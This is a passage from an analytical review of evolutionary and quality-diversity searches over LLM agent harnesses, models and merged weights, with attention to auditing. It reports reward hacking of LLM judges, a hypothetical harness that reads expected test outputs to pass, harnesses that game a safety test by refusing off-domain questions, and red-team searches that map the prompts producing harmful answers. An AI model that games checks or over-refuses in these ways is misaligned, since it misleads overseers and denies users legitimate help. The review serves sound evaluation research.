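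3. The search runs the children on a random sample of the training tasks and screens them.
4. Those that pass run on all the training tasks and compete for their cells under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

At the end, the harness with the best training score gets a single evaluation on test tasks that the search never used.

The screening has four gates. The validity gate checks that the test environment worked, so a crashed sandbox leads to a rerun and doesn't count against the child. The activation gate checks that the new mechanism ran at least once, using a signal the mechanism emits when it triggers. The gain gate requires the child to outperform its parent, and the significance gate requires a gain that would rarely occur by chance. Luo and colleagues merge the last two gates in their formal definition.

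For each task, let δ be the child's success rate over three attempts minus the parent's. If the *n* tasks have an average difference of δ̄ and a standard deviation of *s*, the child passes when

$$z = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s/\sqrt{n}} \geq 1.96.$$

With 36 tasks and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the denominator of *z* is 5 points. A child that gains 10 points passes (*z* = 2.0), and one that gains 8 fails (*z* = 1.6). Comparing the two harnesses task by task keeps differences in task difficulty from adding noise.

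### Where the diversity comes from

Unlike MAP-Elites, HarnessBank always edits the current best. Diversity therefore enters only through recombination, when the editor borrows a mechanism from another cell.

The gates restrict it further, because a child must beat its parent even to take an empty cell, and the parent already has the highest training score in the archive. HarnessBank would have rejected the test runner in the earlier worked grid because it lowered the agent's score at first. Its archive therefore can't preserve stepping stones that lower performance.

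HarnessBank can preserve siblings as well as former champions. Suppose two children in one batch beat their parent by fixing different failures. A single-winner search would keep only the better child and lose the other's fix. HarnessBank keeps both children if they belong to different cells, so the editor can combine their fixes in the next round.

### Results on seven benchmarks

The harnesses improved on every benchmark. The table gives the percentage of attempts at the test tasks that succeeded.

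| Benchmark | Type of task | Original | Evolved | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Controlling apps | 41.3 | 56.7 | 15.4 |
| BrowseComp+ | Web research | 16.9 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| LiveCode | Writing code | 58.1 | 71.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | Mathematics | 54.3 | 66.0 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 36.1 | 45.4 | 9.3 |
| GDPval | Office work | 43.7 | 52.9 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software bugs | 47.4 | 52.6 | 5.1 |

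Six of the gains are statistically significant. The SWE-bench result is inconclusive (*z* = 0.78), because the test set had only 26 tasks.

Luo and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA, a method that evolves only prompts, with similar numbers of task runs. Of the five benchmarks compared, HarnessBank made a significant gain on four, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one (AppWorld, by 10.7 points) and GEPA on none. On LiveCode, GEPA produced no improvement in 47 iterations, which makes sense if a prompt can't stop runaway thinking. On SWE-bench, one of the other two methods scored highest, but again there were too few tasks to tell the methods apart.

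This comparison may have been unfair to the rivals. The paper states that the rivals used Qwen3.6-27B both to write edits and to do the tasks, but it names Claude Opus 4.8 as HarnessBank's editor. If both statements are accurate, HarnessBank had a much stronger model writing its edits, which could account for much of its lead.

None of the experiments tests the system without niches. Luo and colleagues offer two signs that the archive is useful. On most benchmarks the winning harness combines mechanisms from more than one cell, and the accepted edits cover all four locations, not just prompts. But every child starts from the best harness and can inherit its mechanisms, so a single-winner search would also accumulate several fixes. The archive is needed only when a mechanism comes from outside the winner's line of descent, and counting those cases would show how much the archive contributes.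 A better test would keep the editor, gates and budget the same and replace the grid with a plain list of the best harnesses so far.

### False elites

Luo and colleagues also tested their method without the significance gate. They call an elite false if its gain on the test tasks can't be distinguished from noise. On Terminal-Bench 2, the full method admitted no false elites and stopped after ten rounds. Without the significance gate, it admitted two and ran until the 20-round limit. One of the two contained a mechanism that had never run, so its apparent gain was due to chance. A version that also dropped a confirmation step admitted three false elites.

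Removing the significance gate left the final test score unchanged, because the search still selected the same best harness. But two of the archive's cells would be wrongly recorded as holding working fixes, an error that the test score doesn't measure. In this one experiment, the gate more clearly improved the archive's accuracy than the system's performance.

Like the lucky winner among 20 equal variants in the first section, a false elite can arise even if every variant is equally good. Suppose 15 variants each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and the search runs each of them once on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is

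$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063,$$

or about 6 percentage points. The highest of 15 such scores is, on average, about 1.74 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant should appear to solve about 51% of tasks. If someone ran it again, its expected score would be 40%. The run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on LiveCode shows the same pattern: its best agent over 15 generations solved 73.3% of 15 tasks, and on re-evaluation scored 53.3%.

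Niches spread this error across the archive without removing it. If the 15 variants fall evenly into five cells, each elite is the best of three, and its expected measured score is about 45%. The best elite still appears to score 51%. The QD-score is about 227 instead of the true 200, and more proposals would raise it further even if none were better than the existing variants.

The example assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for these variants. If the variants nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others, repeated scores will vary less.

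A significance test reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A useless child has about a 2.5% chance of passing HarnessBank's threshold, so a search that screens 40 useless children has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A child that passes enters the archive if its cell is empty, regardless of its score on the full training set. The final evaluation doesn't have this weakness, because it tests only one harness, on new tasks.

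### Retesting the elites

Robotics researchers met this problem first, because sensors are noisy and a robot can start in slightly different positions. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) treats a variant's quality and descriptor as probability distributions instead of fixed values. The search should then maximise the elites' total expected quality, with each elite in the cell that contains its expected descriptor.

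Noise in the descriptor can reduce diversity as well as inflate scores. *Extract-QD Framework* gives the example of a walking robot that uses four legs while a faulty sensor records three. If it is faster than any true three-legged walker, it takes their cell and none of them can replace it. Similarly, a coding agent that usually uses many tokens could take the cell for low token use if it happened to use few on its only test.

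The archive that a search reports under these conditions is called *illusory*. To measure the error, Flageat and Cully re-evaluate each elite 512 times, take the median values, and place the elites in an empty grid. Some elites move to other cells, and where several land in one cell, only the best remains. The result is the *corrected* archive. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) describes a way to repair a finished archive by searching for more reproducible variants, but it takes at least ten times as many evaluations as the alternatives.

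Other methods deal with noise during the search:

| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every child many times before it competes | Expensive, and can reject fragile variants that might be stepping stones |
| Adaptive sampling | Retests an elite when a child challenges it, and requires the child to win after equally many tests | Tests have to wait for one another |
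| Archive sampling | Retests the whole archive every generation | Too expensive for large archives |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps several variants per cell and lets any newcomer replace one | Slow to settle on the best variant |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | Spends a quarter of its evaluations on retesting elites, and keeps up to eight variants per cell | Leaves fewer evaluations for new children |

*Extract-QD Framework* found that, on a set of simulated robot tasks with different kinds of noise, Extract-MAP-Elites at least matched the best other method on every task and beat all of them at controlling a four-legged robot. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task. In a separate experiment, adding Extract-MAP-Elites' retesting to an established quality-diversity method improved the corrected QD-score on all three tasks without increasing the total number of evaluations.

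With retesting, a cell's recorded quality is no longer guaranteed never to fall. An elite's average can drop, or the elite can move to another cell and leave its old one empty, so several of these methods keep reserves. Retesting is still worthwhile for an auditor, because a score that can fall after more evidence is more trustworthy than one that can only rise.

The number of runs used to correct scores in robotics would be impractical for coding agents. Correcting the scores of nine elites with 512 runs each on 60 tasks would take 276,480 task runs, while each search in the HarnessBank comparison used between 780 and 2,310 runs. Developers could still retest a handful of elites a few times on new tasks. HarnessBank mainly screens candidates before admitting them to the archive, and an elite keeps the training score it had on admission.

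### Descriptors written by a language model

An earlier system, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), used MAP-Elites to evolve opinion pieces, short stories and poems. One language model wrote each new text, and another supplied its quality score and descriptors, such as where a story fell between romance and horror. Such qualities are easy to describe in words but hard to measure with hand-written code.

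The method had a significantly higher QD-score than four alternatives on opinions and stories when the model itself judged the texts. Human readers gave it an only slightly higher QD-score than sampling many texts from one fixed prompt (0.772 against 0.767), and they rated the fixed-prompt texts higher for quality on average (4.13 against 3.90). The other three alternatives did worse on both measures. The readers were co-authors and colleagues who didn't know which method had produced which text.

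The model's category labels matched human judgments more reliably than its quality scores did. Readers agreed with the model's category for 83% of texts from the archive, about as often as two readers agreed with each other (80%). But among texts that the model rated between 0.995 and 1, its ratings correlated less well with human ones. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds wording that the model rates highly but that isn't good. An archive is especially vulnerable to this because it selects the highest-rated text in every cell.

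The axes also left some differences unexplored. Stories about a spy and a politician varied by which of them was the hero, but no axis covered how the two interacted, and many stories focused on the hero and neglected that interaction.

An archive is not always the easiest way to fill niches that people can name. In one experiment, GPT-4 classified poems into five genres and five tones. Evolving the poems gave a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for asking for random poems, but it still missed some cells, including limericks. When the prompt named a target genre and tone, the archive method scored about the same as asking for a randomly chosen combination each time.

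Ordinary software can compute some descriptors instead. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that measures a program's length, branching complexity and general approach. It classifies the approach by looking for loops, functions that call themselves and similar patterns in the code's structure, and this classification was 93.5% accurate in a manual check of 200 programs. An auditor can rerun this kind of classifier and get the same answer. The system achieved 46.4% higher coverage than Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, but it also changed how the search produces and mutates text, so the gain can't be attributed to the descriptors alone.

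### What a wrong label costs

In HarnessBank, an auditor can check where an edit acts by comparing files, but the failure it is meant to fix is a language model's hypothesis. At least one of these hypotheses was wrong. On AppWorld, the editor decided that the task model lacked knowledge, when the task was beyond the model's ability. With the knowledge patch, the model failed the target task in all 24 attempts, and the gate rejected the patch. Luo and colleagues conclude that a wrong label leads at most to a rejected candidate, never to a bad harness.

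This is nearly right as a claim about performance. The gates use scores and activation signals, not explanations, so a patch has to work whatever its label. But labels also determine which harnesses compete. Suppose a child that repairs failed tool calls is labeled "thinking-runaway" and replaces the harness in that cell, just as the four-legged robot displaced the three-legged ones. If the child doesn't contain the old mechanism, the archive loses its only fix for runaways, and the search may have to rediscover it.

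The reply is much less useful to an auditor. The AppWorld error was discovered because the patch failed, but a wrong explanation attached to a successful patch would pass every gate. For example, a mechanism labelled "checks its work before finishing" might really read the expected test output and write code to match it. It would run, raise the score significantly and, if the same trick worked on the test tasks, pass the final evaluation too. The grid would then show a cheat as a sensible repair. Wrong labels can also make the archive look more diverse than it is, if the editor creates two cells by giving one failure two names.

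Some evidence suggests that the labels of successful patches reflect what the patches fix. On AppWorld, the smaller Qwen model mostly failed by returning empty turns, while a larger Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash mostly made careless errors. A checklist aimed at careless errors raised the larger Qwen model's score by 13.6 points and Gemini's by 13.5, but the smaller model's by only 1.2. The smaller model's own patch raised the larger Qwen model's score by only 0.2 points, although it raised Gemini's by 5.8. If the labels were arbitrary, the gains should not match the diagnosed failures this closely.

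An auditor could run a less demanding version of this test within a single search, because the activation signals record the attempts in which a mechanism ran. A real fix for runaways should raise scores mainly on tasks where it ran, and more runaways should end in success. The imagined cheat would raise scores on tasks where no runaway had occurred.

### Safety as a second objective

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved harnesses that coordinate several language-model agents. It also uses niches, but a separate model creates the descriptor by converting each harness's name and code into 12 numbers. The system groups similar harnesses into clusters, which it recalculates each generation. Because the descriptor depends partly on the name, renaming a harness could move it into another niche even if its code stayed the same.

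Unlike MAP-Elites, the system keeps every harness and uses the clusters only to choose parents. In its defensive mode, it measures capability and safety. A harness can become a parent if no other harness in its cluster is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These harnesses form the cluster's *Pareto front*. A harness that scores 60% on capability and 80% on safety can be on the same front as one that scores 80% on capability and 40% on safety.

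Three runs, each lasting 20 generations, used different capability tests. The table shows the harness with the highest combined score in each run, after Rosser and Foerster excluded any that gamed the safety test. The seven hand-designed starting harnesses scored at most 40.8% on safety and between 85.2% and 87.2% on helpfulness.

| Capability test | Safety | Capability | Best starting capability | Helpfulness |
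|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 86.0% | 62.0% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 49.2% | 36.8% | 32.4% | 86.8% |

The paper reports an average safety improvement of 79.4%, the mean of relative gains of 111%, 107% and 21% over the safest starting harness. It also claims that capability stayed the same or rose, which is true on MMLU and GPQA, but on DROP the chosen harness scored 16 points below the best starting one.

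The exclusions matter because the highest safety score, 95.2%, was misleading. Rosser and Foerster found that harnesses could score well on the safety test by refusing to answer any question outside their usual domain, and the top-scoring harness's helpfulness score had fallen to 49.6%. This problem showed up in the helpfulness scores but not in the clusters. As with Mouret and Clune's paper-thin robots, what the researchers could see depended on what they chose to measure.

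The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the niches here either, because it removes the safety objective but keeps the clusters. In an attack mode that rewarded unsafe answers, the search found a harness that gave them 81.6% of the time. That harness's reading score stayed within the range of the starting harnesses, so a capability score alone would not have revealed the unsafe behavior.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) extends the idea of a separate safety objective to the whole harness, on the grounds that other components can undo the gain from improving a single prompt. But a search that trades safety against capability will also keep variants that are capable but unsafe. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards outside the part that the agent can edit and having people review the evolved code before use. HarnessBank similarly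 prevents its editor from changing the evaluation code.

### Different tasks for different branches

Luo and colleagues argue against dividing an archive by task because it would preserve harnesses that suit the tasks used to select them. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches for Agent Harness Optimization* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach close to dividing by task, and its results on new tasks suggest that overfitting isn't inevitable.

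The system runs two searches, or branches, which start with the same harnesses and development tasks. At regular intervals, it counts how many of each branch's top five harnesses solve each task. If one branch has at least two more successful harnesses than the other, it keeps the task and the other branch drops it. If all ten of these harnesses solve a task, both branches drop it.

Each branch also revises the instructions it gives its editor, using its own record of what worked. On mathematics problems, one branch came to focus on checking proposed answers and the other on constructing solutions in free-form prose. At the end, a language model routes each new problem to the best harness from one of the branches.

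The comparison is with Meta-Harness, an earlier method that runs one search on a fixed set of tasks. These are the percentages of new tasks solved:

| Tasks and model | Meta-Harness | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
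| SWE-bench Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 66.0 |

Only the gain with Gemini is large. In the other three settings, the router's lead over Meta-Harness comes to between three and six tasks.

The ablations come closer to isolating the value of diversity than any experiment in the HarnessBank or AgentBreeder papers, because every version keeps two branches and a router. With Gemini, two branches with fixed tasks and instructions scored 51.0%. Adapting only the instructions gave 50.0%, adapting only the tasks gave 54.0%, and adapting both gave 62.0%. Updating the tasks every five iterations instead of every iteration lowered the full method's score to 53.0%. This suggests that giving the branches different targets helps, and that running two searches without doing so helps much less. But these are single runs on 200 problems in the most favourable of the four settings.

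The branches could also have solved different problems by luck. With Gemini, 18 problems were solved only by the first branch's harness and 22 only by the second's. Two runs of a single harness would also be expected to differ on 40 problems if it had an even chance of solving 80 and always solved or always failed each of the rest. The router's choices help to test this, because it chose a branch before either harness ran. It picked the first branch on 12 of the 18 problems that only that branch solved, but on just 4 of the 22 that only the second solved. Luck alone would rarely produce this pattern, so some of the difference is probably real. However, five other versions of the router did less well, and on SWE-bench Lite the published percentages imply that the router chose correctly on only 11 of the 22 tasks that just one branch solved, the number expected by chance.

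The branches also used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens as Meta-Harness in the three settings with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any conclusion about efficiency.

To find out why a branch kept a harness, an auditor would need to know which tasks the branch was using at the time. In the Gemini experiment, the second branch cut its set from 44 problems to 40 at iteration 13, and a new harness took the lead in the same iteration. That harness had solved only 8 of the 40, but the branch had already discarded the problems that every leading harness could solve and those on which the other branch did better.

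## Searches over architectures, training code and weights

The agents in the last two sections ran on models with fixed weights. When the variants are themselves models, they can encode different knowledge, but testing them takes more compute because each new architecture or training rule needs its own training run.

### Architectures

*LLMatic* (Nasir, Earle and colleagues, 2023) searches for neural network architectures, meaning the number, size and arrangement of a network's layers. CodeGen, a language model with 6.1 billion parameters, rewrites the Python code that defines a network. The search trains the new network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and scores its quality by its accuracy on the test photographs. Each run starts from a two-layer network and produces 20 batches of 100 new networks.

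LLMatic has two niche archives, each with 100 cells. The network archive uses two descriptors that ordinary software can compute, the width of the network's widest layer divided by the number of layers and the amount of arithmetic the network performs. The second archive holds the instructions given to CodeGen, described by the choice of prompt (out of 16) and the temperature. A prompt gains a point when its network enters the network archive, loses half a point when the network is rejected, and loses a full point when the network can't be trained. The search favours prompts with more points, which should steer it away from wordings that keep producing the same few designs.

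One ablation kept the prompt archive but replaced the network archive with a plain population of 100 networks, judged on accuracy alone. Over 30 runs, this version did poorly, while a version with network niches and no prompt niches came close to the full method. The plain population also used a different rule for choosing which networks to combine, so niches may not explain the whole gap. Still, this ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of niches than the experiments on self-modifying agents do, and it used far more runs.

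Nasir and colleagues report that more than 20 of the networks in the finished archive were competitive. These networks are structurally diverse, differing in shape and in how much computation they need to run. The experiment didn't measure whether they misclassify different photographs, so they may or may not behave differently. Their reported accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because the search used the test photographs to select them.

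Nasir and colleagues also tested LLMatic on NAS-bench-201, a table of accuracies for 15,625 small architectures. LLMatic averaged 94.26% on CIFAR-10, where the best architecture in the table reaches 94.47%. The best architectures it found for three image datasets ranked second, second and eleventh. These ranks are less impressive than they sound because the search made 2,000 evaluations, and the best of 2,000 different designs picked at random would rank about eighth on average.

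A more recent search evolved *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary coding agent, and selected two of the resulting designs for further tests. The design from early in the run adds a single layer to a known type of probe, while the one from the end has complicated gating and regularisation. The evolved probes improved on the original by less on test data than on validation data. Searches over agents have the same problem when elites owe their high scores partly to luck. AlphaEvolve may have kept niches during the run, but the researchers chose the two designs for their low error rather than their differences.

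### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user marks the blocks of code that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The system draws a parent and several other programs from its database and prompts a Gemini model with them and their scores to get edits to the parent. It applies the edits, runs the new program and adds it to the database with its scores. Users can set up a series of increasingly hard tests, so that weak programs drop out before the tests that take the most compute.

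Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's own training. One routine in that training multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the block size. It developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes that engineers had been using, and Novikov and colleagues tested it on the rest. The new rule made the routine 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine took up only about 5% of training time. The calculation itself stayed the same, so the new rule did not change what Gemini learned.

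Later applications involve more of the model itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. The update also mentions progress on building blocks for neural networks and regular use of the system in designing Google's AI chips.

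None of these results shows whether niches helped. Neither do the ablations, because none of them kept the stored programs and removed only the niches. Novikov and colleagues removed five components one at a time and tested each removal on one or both of two mathematical problems. The version without evolution gave the model the same initial program every time, so it tested whether keeping any earlier results helps. The other versions lacked background information in the prompt, evolution of the prompts themselves, the ability to edit a whole file, or the stronger of the two Gemini models. Every version did worse than the full system.

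*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system of the same type, makes that comparison. It tests two forms of MAP-Elites against a plain population that admits any program better than its worst member. One form uses a regular grid, and the other spreads a fixed number of cells evenly through the descriptor space, as LLMatic does. The paper concludes that MAP-Elites was "clearly necessary" to beat AlphaEvolve's results, and the evenly spread cells gave the best average score. This is good evidence that niches can improve a search over programs written by a language model. However, the programs were algorithms for benchmark problems, and the paper compares their scores, not how varied the surviving programs were.

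### What the program databases contain

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's selection method in one sentence, as "inspired by a combination of the MAP elites algorithm" and island populations, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. The sentence doesn't specify the descriptors, the number of cells or islands, or the rule for replacing a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of what the system uses to measure diversity, but these examples only suggest what the descriptors might be.

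Papers on systems modelled on AlphaEvolve give more detail. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) lists its default settings. The system keeps up to 25 programs on five islands, and every 25 iterations some of the best move to neighbouring islands. A separate archive holds ten programs, five of which go into each prompt as examples. The three descriptors are performance, complexity and diversity. Complexity and diversity depend on how a program's code compares with that of the other programs, so its position can change when they do, even if its own code stays the same.

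Performance is an odd choice of descriptor because it reserves cells for programs that perform badly. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which evolves fast low-level code for graphics chips, similarly uses an archive with one axis for complexity and another for a score that combines correctness and speed. Old, slow versions may be useful as parents, but keeping them can fill an archive with programs that differ mainly in quality. Experiments on merged models, described below, suggest that this can be a serious weakness.

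Publishing a search method's settings does not disclose the population of programs it produced. The AlphaEvolve white paper gives final results and one long example of an evolved program, but an outsider can't use these to reconstruct the population or its family tree. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that each program's entry records its ancestry and parents, so a company that runs its own search on the cloud version could trace a program's descent. That version has been generally available since July 2026, according to an update to the launch announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

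### Evolving reinforcement-learning algorithms

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, March 2026) applied the same kind of search to how models learn. In reinforcement learning, an *update rule* turns a system's experience of rewards into changes to its weights. The researchers had a language model write whole update rules as code. They banned several standard ingredients, such as learning from a prediction of future rewards, to push the search towards unfamiliar rules.

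The search uses islands without niches. A child enters an island if it scores at least the island's average, and it replaces the weakest member. The search protects diversity somewhat when it combines two parents. It picks the first mainly for quality, then scores possible partners half on quality and half on how many edits separate their code from the first parent's. This avoids crossing a rule with its near-copy, but the edit count measures only structural diversity.

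Scoring a candidate takes 25 training runs, five from scratch on each of five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. A generation took about 30 hours on four high-end chips, so ten generations would take more than 12 days. Averaging over repeated runs makes the scores more reliable than most in agent research, but the scores use only each run's best result during training, which favours rules with erratic performance.

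The best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 with GPT-5.2 as the mutation operator, and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model had only two runs, but the ranges are far apart, so the choice of language model mattered. Sygkounas and colleagues also report that the best score rose throughout every run, but it could hardly have fallen, since each new rule replaces the weakest one.

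After further tuning, the evolved algorithms were competitive with established ones. The tuning began with one winner from each run, so the final evaluation doesn't measure the value of the rest of the population.

### CycleQD and merged weights

Searches over weights usually don't use a language model as the mutation operator. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) began with three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, trained separately as experts in coding, database queries and operating-system tasks. They made new models by *merging*, which combines the weights of existing models arithmetically.

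For each expert, let τ be the difference between its weights and those of the original model, θ with the subscript "base". A child of two parents has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_1 + \frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_2,$$

where ω₁ and ω₂ are random numbers. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.60 in the first parent and 0.46 in the second. If ω₁ is 3 and ω₂ is 1, the child gets 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.565.

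Merging alone can produce only mixtures of the three experts. A mutation step therefore splits each matrix of differences into its main components (by singular value decomposition) and strengthens or weakens each one at random. In the ablations, this step raised the average score from 49.4% to 51.7%, while adding random noise to the weights lowered it to 48.5%.

CycleQD keeps three archives of models, one each for skill at coding, databases and operating systems. In the coding archive, the coding score is the quality and the other two scores are the descriptors, each divided into 15 ranges. Each cell therefore holds the best coder found among models with a given level of skill at databases and operating systems. The archives take turns supplying the parents, one per generation, but every child competes for a place in all three. After 1,200 generations, CycleQD merges the best model from each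 archive into one.

| Method | Coding | Databases | Operating systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Simple average of the three experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Merging with NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

The merged model came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time. But its lead over NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that optimizes all three scores at once without cells, was less than one point. Kuroki and colleagues attribute the lead partly to CycleQD's mutation step, which their NSGA-II search lacked. Without that step, and with parents chosen at random, CycleQD scored 49.4%, below NSGA-II. Rotating the archives helped, since three separate searches with fixed roles scored 47.6%. All these figures come from the single merged model at the end, so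 they don't measure how many tasks the models in the archives could solve between them.

### Successors that drop the cells

Sakana AI, which developed CycleQD, has since moved away from fixed cells. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, replaced them with competition for credit. Each task is worth one point, which the models that solve it share. If *s*(*xⱼ* | θᵢ) is 1 when model *i* solves task *j* and 0 otherwise, the model's quality is

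$$f(\theta_i) = \sum_j \frac{s(x_j \mid \theta_i)}{\sum_k s(x_j \mid \theta_k)}.$$

A model that solves 20 tasks, each of which ten models in the population can solve, earns 2 points. A model that solves only three tasks, but is the only one to solve them, earns 3 points and is more likely to survive. This scoring rewards rare abilities without requiring anyone to decide in advance which differences matter.

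Abrantes and colleagues compared this method with MAP-Elites and a plain population by merging a mathematics model with one trained to shop on websites. All three used the same number of evaluations and the same basic merging formula. Over three runs, their method averaged 63.5% across the two skills, while MAP-Elites and the plain population both averaged 60.1%. MAP-Elites' niches therefore made no difference to the best model, unlike in LLMatic and CodeEvolve.

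The descriptors are a likely explanation. The MAP-Elites grid divided models by their scores on the two skills, so some of its 16 cells were reserved for models that were bad at both. The archive kept these models, and its members differed more and more in which tasks they solved, but population task coverage stayed lower than under competition for credit. The plain population ended up as copies of a single model. LLMatic's cells separate networks by size rather than by score, and both large and small networks can be good.

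Luck can inflate coverage here too. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that if 20 models guess at random which of ten digits is in an image, at least one will be right 87.8% of the time.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by comparing a population with repeated runs of one model. Its system, AC/DC, merges models while another language model invents increasingly difficult tasks for them. AC/DC describes each model by the tasks that model solves and chooses survivors with Dominated Novelty Search, the gridless method from the earlier section on MAP-Elites. At the end, it picks a small team of models that together solve as many of the invented tasks as possible.

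On standard benchmarks, eight AC/DC models covered 69.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for eight models from CycleQD. This favours AC/DC, the newer method, especially as CycleQD had optimised for benchmark data and AC/DC had not. A more revealing comparison is with one ordinary model that answered every question eight times, which covered almost as many tasks as the eight AC/DC models. AC/DC's lead averaged only 2.0 points across four model families, and most of that came from DeepSeek, where the lead was 7.0 points. For the other three families, the differences were −1.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points.

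Removing Dominated Novelty Search lowered coverage by 2.4 points for teams of three but only 0.9 for teams of eight, so selecting for diversity seems to help a little, and more in small teams. When a system had to pick one of the eight answers, AC/DC's average lead over the repeated model fell to about one point.

### What an auditor can read

The record of a change means something different at each level.

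| Variant | Record of the change | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | Edited prompts, tools and control code | Often, what the agent will do differently |
| Architecture | Edited definition of the layers | The network's shape and cost, but not its accuracy |
| Training code | Edited training procedure | How training will differ, but not what the model will learn |
| Merged weights | Parents, mixing proportions and rescaling factors | How to rebuild the model, but not what it can do |

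Readable code has practical value. Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning to schedule jobs in its data centres partly because engineers could interpret and debug the resulting program. In another project, human experts confirmed that an evolved version of attention, a core operation in Gemini-style models, was correct for every possible input, a check nobody could do on a network of learned weights.

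A readable change may still be hard to explain. The long example in the white paper compares a program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices with a version 15 mutations later. The reader can see that the program now adds noise during the search and penalises numbers that aren't multiples of a half. But one new comment mentions a smaller starting scale, and the next mentions increasing the scale slightly, while the code multiplies the scale by 0.2. The second comment could be left over from an intermediate version with an even smaller scale. Readers would need the separate changes from the 15 steps to check this, or to see which of the additions improved the score.

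Merged weights are in one respect easier to audit than code written by a language model. An auditor who has the parent models, the mixing proportions and the random numbers can repeat the arithmetic and get the same child model, whereas a language model may write a different edit each time. An auditor could trace CycleQD's final model back to its three experts in the same way. But someone has to run the merged model to find out whether the merge added a skill, removed a safeguard or both.

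The auditor's findings then depend on the tests. AC/DC's list of solved tasks can help an auditor spot a model that answers chemistry questions the others get wrong, as one of its models did, but not a harmful habit that none of the tasks brings out.

### Maps of fixed models

MAP-Elites can also help with this kind of testing. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, kept each model fixed and filled an archive with prompts instead of models. The archive is a 25-by-25 grid. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority the writer claims. A language model assigns both values. Two other models score the response in ten categories of harm, and the highest score, from 0 to 1, becomes the prompt's quality. Each cell keeps the prompt that produced the most harmful response.

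Munshi and colleagues searched for 15,000 steps on each of three models:

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63.0% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
| Average harm score in filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest harm score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cells scoring above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Llama-3-8B's map is almost uniformly bad, with a few narrow bands of lower scores at particular levels of claimed authority. GPT-OSS-20B's map has clusters of harmful responses, mainly among direct requests, with safe cells scattered between them. GPT-5-Mini's is nearly flat. The highest score alone would not distinguish the first two models, but the maps suggest that Llama-3-8B fails almost everywhere and GPT-OSS-20B fails in particular regions.

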